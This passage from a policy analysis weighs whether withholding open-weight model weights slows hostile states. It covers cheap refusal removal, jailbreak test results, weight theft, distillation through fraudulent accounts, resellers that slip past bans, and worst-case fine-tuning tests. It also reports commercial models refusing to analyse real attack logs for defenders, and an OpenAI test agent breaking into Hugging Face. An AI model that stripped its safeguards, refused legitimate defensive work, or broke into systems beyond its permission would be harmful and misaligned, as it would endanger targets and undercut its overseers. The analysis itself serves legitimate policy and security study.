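Chinese developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, make some of the strongest open models, but they trail the best American closed models. A government in this position could ask a domestic company for a model before its safety training, or have the company do the military post-training itself. It would then spend no time removing safeguards. It would still have to wait for its own developers to build the model it needs, unless it obtained a foreign one, but the wait would be somewhat shorter than for everyone else because it could get the model before public release.

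Most countries have no developer near the frontier and depend on what others publish, so every step adds to their breakout time, including removing the safeguards. Only these states' breakout time would depend much on safeguards built into released weights, if anyone could make such safeguards durable. They are also likely to have fewer engineers, test ranges and secure servers, so adaptation and fielding would take them longer and removal would be a smaller share of the total. A small state with a good cyber unit would be an exception, closer to the fast case.

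| Type of state | Likely source of the model | What refusal delays today |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts leading closed developers | A contract | Little, unless every suitable supplier objects to the use |
| Has developers behind the frontier | Its own companies | Almost nothing, if they cooperate |
| Depends on others' releases | Published weights | About a day per model, often in parallel with other work |

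### Individuals and small groups

The effect of refusal training on a state is best measured by how long the state takes to get round it. A state is a single actor with a budget, and it won't abandon a military programme because a model refuses to help. For individuals, the number who give up matters more, because many people may think of misusing a model and many of them are not very determined. A safeguard that a state could remove in a day might still turn away most of these people.

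In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit tasks, but it refused most of 30 other requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Someone who types in a criminal request and tries a public jailbreak would therefore probably fail, while a professional who gives the model a technical task without mentioning the purpose would not be refused. The model was less strict about biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models CAISI tested.

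CAISI notes that these results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and did not modify the weights. It also measured the model's behavior, not whether refusals deterred anyone. Given the free tools described earlier and the ready-made copies with the safety training already removed, refusals deter only people who don't know about these options or don't bother with them, though that may still be a lot of people. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with high-end processors. Few individuals have such hardware, so most would use a model of this size through a hosting company, which may add its own safeguards.

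### A pause set by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, called for a pause in AI development modelled on the 2015 Iran deal. It would set the limit by breakout time, whereas most pause proposals would stop at a fixed point, such as today's best models or a maximum amount of computing power. No one would be allowed to have a model from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach a gravely dangerous level in less than two to three years. The proposal defines that level as AI that can fully automate its own improvement or enable biological attacks on people.

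The Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of one year. The proposal's target is three years because AI progress is harder to predict. Each better AI model helps researchers build its successor, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't speed up the enrichment of the next batch. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger may therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. With a three-year target, governments would still have time to react if the true figure turned out to be as low as one year.

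The authority in charge of the pause would mainly control how capable models may be and how many AI chips any one organization may hold. It could allow a stronger model if it also lowered the chip limit. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority might tighten the limits by ordering developers to destroy their best models and go back to the previous generation.

This kind of breakout differs from military conversion because the team is developing a capability that does not exist yet. The pause would lengthen the wait in the sum above, and refusals are not part of the calculation.

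Open models set everyone's starting point. The proposal favours destroying the weights of leading closed models, at least GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's latest, but this would set developers back no further than the best open model already in circulation. The proposal puts open models six to eight months behind the frontier and self-improving AI one to two years ahead of it. Together, those guesses put the best open model roughly 18 to 32 months from self-improving AI at the current pace. Destroying the closed models might therefore fail to secure even the two-year minimum, and chip restrictions would have to make up the difference.

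Each stronger open release would shorten that time for every country at once, and the authority could not undo this by ordering the weights destroyed. Under the proposal, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold whenever a model above the limit gets out. This could be effective against a team that needs a large data centre to develop the next model. It would do much less to stop a state that only wants to run the released model, which takes far fewer chips than training a better one.

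## Is the release decision the only chokepoint?

According to step 6, the decision to publish a model's weights is the last chance to keep the capability from a hostile military. That would be wrong if a state could get a comparable capability even if the developer never published anything, or if something could still slow the state down after the weights were out. Both are true for some states, but a developer that publishes still permanently gives up much of its control.

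### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer can't undo publication, and people keep discovering what a model can do long after its release. If someone finds after six months that a published model is unexpectedly good at attacking power stations, the developer can't add a filter or limit the model to vetted customers. Anyone with a copy also benefits from later improvements in the software that runs the model.

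The developer also stops seeing how people use the model, which can be a serious loss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity by the company's own users between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The group used Claude at nearly every stage of its operations against more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have seen what it was doing.

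But monitoring didn't stop the group from copying the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stealing the development software for a drone's vision system. Anthropic's ban on users in China didn't keep the Chinese government out either. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), which covers the same findings, Chinese officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and to pick possible targets for "control". So hosting a model gives the developer a chance to notice a state user and cut it off, but it doesn't guarantee keeping the state out.

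### Stealing the weights

The most direct way around a refusal to publish a model is to steal it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that places OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection of their weights at or just below level 3 of a five-level scale. The scale was devised by RAND, a research institute that has long worked on US national security. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

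The newspaper cited two unnamed people and reported a vulnerability, without claiming that a state has taken either company's weights. But if the rating is right, withholding a model's weights protects them from a capable intelligence service only until that service seriously tries to steal them.

Stolen weights would be the best possible substitute for openly released ones, because they are the model itself. The thief could remove the refusals just as it would with an open model. It would also have good reason to keep the weights secret, so theft would probably give the capability to one state, whereas publication gives it to everyone.

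### Copying a model from its outputs

A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

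The numbers have grown much larger since then. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies, say the Chinese government likely knew, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They say it has significantly shortened development times and lowered costs.

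The details warrant caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports, wants the US government's help against them. Some of the agencies' dates also conflict. They say that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. No one has measured how much the copying helped, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's AI sector. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

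Even so, the volume of traffic and the switching between accounts suggest that these companies thought the answers were worth a lot of trouble.

It is less clear whether a copy includes the capabilities that a developer's filters block. The three agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters may therefore explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. But Anthropic says that in its own experiments a copied model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, filters provide some protection against copying, but less than The Decoder's explanation implies.

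A copied model may also refuse fewer requests, since Anthropic says its safeguards don't transfer. This makes little difference to a state that could remove the safeguards anyway.

It is also uncertain whether what a Chinese company copies reaches the Chinese military. The US government has designated Alibaba a "Chinese military company", but that doesn't show that the military uses anything Alibaba copied. Alibaba has also challenged the designation, saying the claim has "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

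Distillation requires access to the original model, so developers can limit it by restricting who uses the model, before they consider publishing weights. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Opening a closed model to ordinary customers is therefore also an important decision, because it gives rivals a chance to copy part of the model's capability even if the developer keeps the weights private.

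### Using someone else's account

A state that only wants to use a closed model can buy access through an intermediary. Resellers known as "transfer stations" open accounts with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards, then pass on requests from users the developer has barred. OpenAI described similar networks in a letter to a US congressional committee in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

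People who work for states already use these services. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to draft a complete grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses.

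Rented access to a model is a much weaker substitute for having its weights. The model still refuses some requests, and the developer can ban the account and may read what the user types. In one case, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national programme, but Anthropic still worked out what was happening. A defence ministry might use such an account for some research or code, but it would be unwise to run an intelligence system on it.

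### Waiting for another developer to publish

The state's easiest route is to wait for someone else to release a comparable model. It then gets weights it can run in private, without having to steal anything or deceive anyone.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a capable reasoning model that no American developer controlled. Withholding a model therefore delays other states only until somebody publishes an equivalent, which has recently taken about four to seven months. The delay can be longer for particular skills, such as browser exploits, where Kimi K3 failed.

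The "release decision" in step 6 is a series of decisions by competing companies in different countries. The weights become public when the least cautious developer able to make the model releases them, so withholding works as a chokepoint only if every such developer holds back.

### How much a release adds

These routes don't help everyone equally, since an intelligence service can steal weights and a hospital's IT department can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically.

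Suppose a developer keeps its model closed. Each group that wants the capability looks for a substitute and finds one at a random time. Commey assumes that the chance of success stays constant however long the group has been looking. If a group's success rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, so a group with a rate of 0.95 waits 1.05 years on average.

The probability that a group is still looking after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Now let *q* be the capability that the model gives to anyone who has it:

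- If the developer publishes the weights, the group has *q* from the start.
- If the developer withholds them, the group has *q* at time *t* only if it has already found a substitute, so its expected capability is *q* × (1 − e^(−λ*t*)).
- The difference, *q* × e^(−λ*t*), is what the release adds.

A release therefore adds capability only to the extent that the group would otherwise still be looking for a model. The table applies the formula to Commey's rates, which are illustrative, not estimates. Opportunists are people with few resources who would misuse a model if it were easy to get.

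| Group | Rate λ | Average wait | Added after 6 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.62*q* | 0.39*q* | 0.15*q* |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.70*q* | 0.50*q* | 0.25*q* |
| Opportunists with no substitute | near 0 | indefinite | nearly *q* | nearly *q* | nearly *q* |

A state that can use recent open models may have a higher rate than Commey's adversary. If its average wait is four to seven months, a release adds only 0.05*q* to 0.18*q* after a year. But with a four-month average, it still adds 0.78*q* after one month, so withholding mainly affects what the state can do in the first few months. (Commey warns that the lag between releases isn't the same as the time a particular state needs to get a usable substitute, so these figures are only rough.)

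When a group has several routes, the model adds their rates together, so closing one route doesn't delay the group much while a faster one stays open. Suppose, for illustration, that the adversary's rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.50 for foreign releases, 0.30 for copying and 0.15 for theft. Perfect security against theft would lower the total to 0.80 and lengthen the average wait from 1.05 to 1.25 years, or by about ten weeks.

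In the extreme case where a state already has an adequate substitute, publishing the model adds nothing to that state's capability. Withholding the model can then affect only other people, including those who defend against that state.

### Why the model doesn't favour release by itself

At these rates, a release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, which may look like an argument for publishing. There is some evidence that restrictions hold defenders back. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial models, but these refused to process real attack material, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Commey notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison, and that the incident doesn't show that publishing more weights would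 have prevented the attack.

But the defenders' advantage in the table is only 0.11*q* after one year, while opportunists gain nearly all of *q*. If defenders prevent as much harm with each unit of capability as a sophisticated adversary causes, opportunists would cancel out that advantage by causing only about 11 percent as much harm per unit. Release also has the disadvantage that the model can never be withdrawn.

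The comparison also assumes that the model is equally useful to both sides. Elsewhere, Commey sets the model's value at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those figures, the release helps adversaries more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that.

Defenders might also be the faster group. In another of Commey's examples, their rate is 1.5 and the adversary's is 0.2, so after a year the release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defenders. The adversary here could be a small hostile state with no AI companies, and the defenders could be security firms that already buy the best closed models. The release decision could be a chokepoint for such a state.

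Commey compares four policies: keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost none. Commey also puts a value on the ordinary benefits of access and on irreversibility. With the paper's basic settings, the head start does best and publishing with safeguards is a close second.

A head start works only if defenders put their protections in place before the adversary finds a substitute. With the basic settings, they manage this about 72 percent of the time. If defenders take two years on average and the adversary takes three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

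Commey also ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of settings. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start in 31 percent, keeping the model hosted in 18 percent, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. When Commey allowed the settings to vary more widely, hosting was best in 32 percent of combinations and publishing with safeguards in 33 percent. These percentages reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

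Several assumptions behind the model matter for states:

- **The chance of finding a substitute stays constant.** In reality, a comparable open model is unlikely to appear the day after a closed one and becomes more likely over the following months.
- **Groups find substitutes independently.** But a foreign release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. It gives adversaries an advantage only if defenders can't run the model or aren't allowed to use it.
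- **A substitute is either adequate or useless.** Kimi K3 is good enough for some cyber work and well behind the best closed models on other kinds.
- **Everyone can use published weights immediately.** Commey relaxes this in one test. There, publishing at once beat a head start only when defenders put the model to use sooner than adversaries did.
- **The developer sticks to its policy.** A company that promises to keep a model closed doesn't change its mind.
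- **Sophisticated adversaries can remove the default safeguards.** They therefore gain as much from a model with safeguards as from one without.

The last assumption fits the evidence on removing refusals, although that evidence is thinner for the largest models. It fits less well if a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because the model would then have a lower *q* for the filtered subject, at least for a state without experts of its own. Commey does assume that safeguards deter some misuse by opportunists (62 percent in the basic settings) and slightly slow defenders' work, but nobody has measured either effect.

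### What can still slow a state after release

Some controls survive the release of a model's weights, including limits on access to the computers needed to run them. The table gives a rough judgement of whom each control could slow.

| Control | Effect on a state | Effect on an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to run the model | Limits large-scale use, and may stop a poor or heavily sanctioned state | Puts the largest models out of reach, unless a company hosts them |
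| Export controls on chips | Can slow the training of later models and limit large-scale use | Little |
| Monitoring of data centres | Can reveal a large training run, but not the modification of a released model | None |
| Hosting platforms | Almost none | Deters casual users |

The number of chips needed to run a model varies widely. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good home computer can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3. At the $10 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, running 64 of them continuously would cost $640 an hour, or about $5.6 million a year. Most defence ministries could afford that, though few individuals could.

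A state that wanted to analyse a whole country's communications, or run thousands of cyber agents at once, might need many times as many chips as one installation has. But individual tasks can be very cheap. Commey cites UK AISI estimates, based on advertised prices, that a long test attack on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A chip shortage is more likely to limit how often a state can use an open model than to prevent it from using one at all.

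Chips are easier to control than weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that they are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. It also notes that developers can get around chip controls by using smuggled chips or renting computing power in another country.

These weaknesses matter much more when a state needs only a few dozen chips. Keeping 64 processors out of a country is very difficult, but keeping out the many thousands needed to train a leading model is more realistic. US export controls work mostly at this larger scale, and the US has both loosened and tightened them. Under a January 2026 rule, officials decide case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which they would normally have refused before. Guidance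 in May confirmed that companies headquartered in certain restricted countries still need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world.

Commey judges that chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained. In the model above, the controls lower the rate at which states find substitutes but do little about a substitute that is already public. Osmonbekov reports that current controls also don't cover large-scale copying of a model from its outputs. Copying still requires hardware, however, and Klein told Fox News that advanced chips still "very much matter".

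### Watching data centres

Governments could also try to monitor data centres. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Inspectors could find evidence of a large run before the model was finished, because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and months of organization.

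Checking the declarations would raise the inspection problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because the same data centre may serve both civilian and military programmes. Inspectors who asked how a government's chips are connected and how heavily it uses them would also learn how quickly it could mobilize its computing power for war. If the government restricts what inspectors can see, the other side has more reason to doubt it and asks for more access, which increases the worry about spying. Daley thinks this cycle can be slowed but not stopped.

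Technical fixes are also uncertain. Some experts told the UN board that checks built into the chips could be ready for mass production in two years for tens of millions of dollars. Others thought checks good enough to use between states were impossible.

Even a successful agreement of this kind would miss most military conversion of open models, because conversion takes little computing. No realistic limit on training runs would catch the few hundred GPU-hours used in the earlier studies of refusal removal and defence training. A state can also get better results from an existing model by using more computing power for each answer, which requires no new training.

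Monitoring could help most before release, by warning other countries that someone is training a much more capable model. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". This is especially true when the developer intends to publish the weights.

### Hosting platforms

Most people get open models from a few websites, which can remove files. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) examined how the largest of these sites, Hugging Face, uses this power. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or write malicious code, but a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed to do any of these things.

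In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator advertised it for offensive cyber work. It left up the same person's other models, including another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, as well as models that other people had advertised for cyberattacks. The company didn't explain why it removed only that one. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a free tool for removing refusals, says that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine" and that this doesn't mean anyone will misuse it.

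Stricter enforcement would probably reduce casual misuse, because many people would only use a model that someone else had already altered. Determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is concerned that the site makes altered models available "to one and all".

Removing models stripped of their safety training from a hosting platform would barely affect a state, because an intelligence agency can download the developer's original files on release day and keep them. To stop that, the platform would have to refuse to host the original model, and the developer could then publish the files on its own website.

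Another possible chokepoint is the companies that run altered models for customers, since they let people without the hardware use large models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one that offers a version of GLM-5.3 through a web browser. The company says it wants to help security teams imitate attackers, but it hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks. A government could require such checks and make these services keep records, as banks must. That might deter individuals and help police find some of them, but a state with its own servers wouldn't need the service.

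### Protecting the targets

The conversion work described earlier gives outsiders further opportunities to block or detect a breakout. For a weapon, they can try to block the supply of drones, sensors and components, or watch the field trials. Cyber operations offer fewer such opportunities, but defenders can fix the flaws an attacker would use.

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a public-private clearinghouse that collects software flaws found using AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Work like this could slow any attacker, including a state, whether the attacker's model came from a public release, a theft or a contract. How much it helps depends on how quickly organizations install the fixes, and Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on that.

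## What can a release decision test, and who makes it?

A state that downloads a model can remove its refusals, so a developer deciding whether to publish has to judge how dangerous the model would be without them. Developers have mostly reported how often a new open model refused unsafe prompts, which describes only the version they released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which the developer trains its own model for misuse and measures how dangerous it becomes.

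This worst-case fine-tuning test assumes that premise 3 is true and that the attacker will get past the refusals. It then measures the capability in the weights, which is the subject of premise 1.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran the test before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, using the larger of its two versions, which has about 120 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a computing budget of at least a million dollars and the ability to collect specialized data, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker with OpenAI's own best training methods.

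OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general scientific ability. This extends the evidence on cheap removal beyond the 70-billion-parameter models described earlier, though these researchers are not typical attackers.

The researchers then tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was far below the danger level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

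OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The company had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so o3 was a convenient point of comparison.

One biology test shows why a reviewer has to remove a model's refusals before testing it. The test required written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored above the researchers' approximate baseline of 20 percent for human experts.

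| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Level or ahead |
| Four external biology tests | About level on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Behind | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both scored 0 percent without hints | Not compared |

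The altered model scored below o3 on most of the tests, but the two were about equal on the external biology tests, which were run with the non-profit SecureBio. The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. The small improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

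Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing it. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of the simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different and apparently harder simulated attack in one of ten attempts. A developer can't use the now outdated gpt-oss results to defend a 2026 release, but it can run the same kind of test.

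### What the test can miss

A state might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did by using better training data rather than more skilful training, since OpenAI is probably better at training models than almost any government. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete. It contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, though an established cyber unit would have some. The researchers also didn't try to put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though they think doing so might have raised the scores further.

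A patient attacker can also try the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but a state could make them without that risk while searching for flaws in a copy of the software on its own machines.

Tools are another source of error. The researchers gave the model a browser and a command line, and they note that other teams got better results by dividing the work among several agents. Anyone who has the weights can add such tools years later, so the developer's test measures only what the model could do with the tools available at the time.

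The biology threshold doesn't fit the military question well either, because it concerns novices. A model too weak to help a novice make a pathogen could still save a state laboratory some months of work, while a model that does help novices could be of no use to that laboratory. The cyber tests are more relevant, since OpenAI expects advanced attackers to cause most of the catastrophic harm in that field.

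The researchers also did not test intelligence analysis, planning or other staff work. That was reasonable, because a test of general military usefulness would rule out almost any model worth publishing. A model that summarizes maintenance reports well for an airline will also do it well for an air force. A release review can realistically look for a few severe capabilities, and a model that passes may still be useful to an army in many other ways.

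Finally, a release decision depends on what the model is compared with. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to what gpt-oss would add to existing open models, since nobody can intervene after release. They trained only gpt-oss for misuse, so they probably overstated its lead over the other models. Comparing each release only with the last can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten releases in a row each score three points more than their predecessor, each one looks harmless, but the score rises by 30 points in total. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

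### Who publishes such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open language models released between January and October 2025, one from each of ten organizations. Only OpenAI reported testing its own model by tampering with it. Six organizations mentioned selecting training data for safety, mostly in a few sentences or a paragraph. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages.

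Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may do more than it reports. Even so, a government that wanted to know how dangerous these models could become would have found a published answer for only one of them.

There is little sign that this has changed. Hadley knew of no such test for a major open release and seems to have overlooked the gpt-oss study, but no later study has turned up. The public information about GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two of the strongest open models of 2026, covers staged access and tests of the models as released.

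Developers have some reason not to run the test. It costs money and needs specialists, and a bad result would be awkward for a company that had already announced a release date. The test also leaves the developer with a model trained for misuse, which it has to protect from theft. OpenAI did not release the altered versions of gpt-oss.

### What the November 2026 framework asks for

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has since helped write guidance on what a release review should contain. It produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework covers only open models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier, and developers can ignore it.

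Tse and colleagues say that before an open release, the reviewer must assess what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. They define such an attacker as one with technical expertise, private data, and money and computing power comparable to the developer's. Many states would fit that description, so the test in their framework is roughly the right one.

The reviewer then considers four things together:

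- where and how people will be able to use the model
- who might misuse it
- what it can do at its worst
- how well society could withstand the harm

The risk is unacceptable when the first three outweigh the fourth. An open model should reach the danger threshold at a lower capability than a closed one, because the developer can't screen users or stop abuse after release. The threshold could also move over time, for example if hospitals and power companies became much better at fixing software flaws.

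Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped or trained for misuse | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or keep the model hosted while the review continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line in a field such as biological threats or cyber offence | Suspend or postpone the release |

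The condition for the green zone applies to the model after its safety training has been removed, so a developer couldn't meet it by showing that the released version reliably refuses harmful requests.

The framework is vaguer about where the boundaries lie. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each of the four considerations, which leaves much to the discretion of whoever decides, usually the developer. The amount of scrutiny would also depend on how the model compares with closed ones. A release that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only a simplified check. Since the best open models have recently trailed by several months, they might seldom face the strictest review even as they become more capable. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by asking developers to review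 the cumulative trend periodically.

Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is their example of a cautious release. The company announced it on 14 August 2026 and let vetted security partners evaluate it first. It then widened access and later released the weights, once it had finished its safety evaluations. By early October, people had put versions without the safeguards on Hugging Face, so the partners had at most about seven weeks' head start.

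A staged release gives defenders time and may reveal problems, but if the last stage is full publication, a state only has to wait for it. The other options in the yellow zone, such as restricting downloads to approved users, could keep the model from some states for longer, though a leak by any approved user would end that protection.

### Kimi K3

Developers still decide whether to publish their models' weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on how reviewers should describe likely attackers, calls this "an ongoing, concrete choice that AI model developers face". Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows how much governments can influence that choice when the developer is in another country.

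Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 without the weights, which it planned to publish by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the model on 23 July. The evaluators had learned a good deal in a week, but their work was much narrower than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and covered only cyber capability. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score came from a single set of 41 tasks. They tested the model as Moonshot launched it, before anyone had trained it further.

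They also noted that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and there were no consequences for actions that would normally set off an alarm. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access.

Moonshot then published the weights on schedule. TechInformed reports that Moonshot added a technical report and a custom licence. A licence may restrain companies that worry about lawsuits but is unlikely to restrain a foreign military.

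Fuller testing could begin only after that. UK AISI had said in July that it would run its usual tests for open models on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own hardware, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on short technical tasks, including several that involved breaking into browsers or moving between machines. The model was particularly good at adapting published attack techniques to turn partial access into a complete attack. These results are consistent with its failure on the browser flaws in the government test, which used different tasks, but they make the model look more useful to an attacker than that failure alone would suggest.

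A government that finds something alarming in a model a few days before publication can warn the people who would be attacked and try to persuade the developer to wait. The British and American institutes couldn't order a Chinese company to delay a release. A Chinese regulator might be able to, and so might an American one if the developer were American.

A warning helps only if someone publishes it. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The official considers the Kimi K3 assessment proof that allied governments can test a new model and publish the results in days.

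### The dispute over prohibiting open weights

The Kimi K3 release came during an American debate about whether governments should restrict open models. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the Trump administration to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a joint statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. Microsoft put the number at more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

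Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the statement's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Outsiders can examine an open model and report its flaws. If everybody relies on a few closed models, one breach or failure could affect them all.

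Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI did not sign at first either, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see this". Xinhua listed OpenAI among 32 signatories the next day.

Many of the signatories would gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Hugging Face hosts them, and the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued that running open models in customers' own data centres would cut costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). These interests don't make their argument wrong, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, have commercial reasons to prefer that open models be used less.

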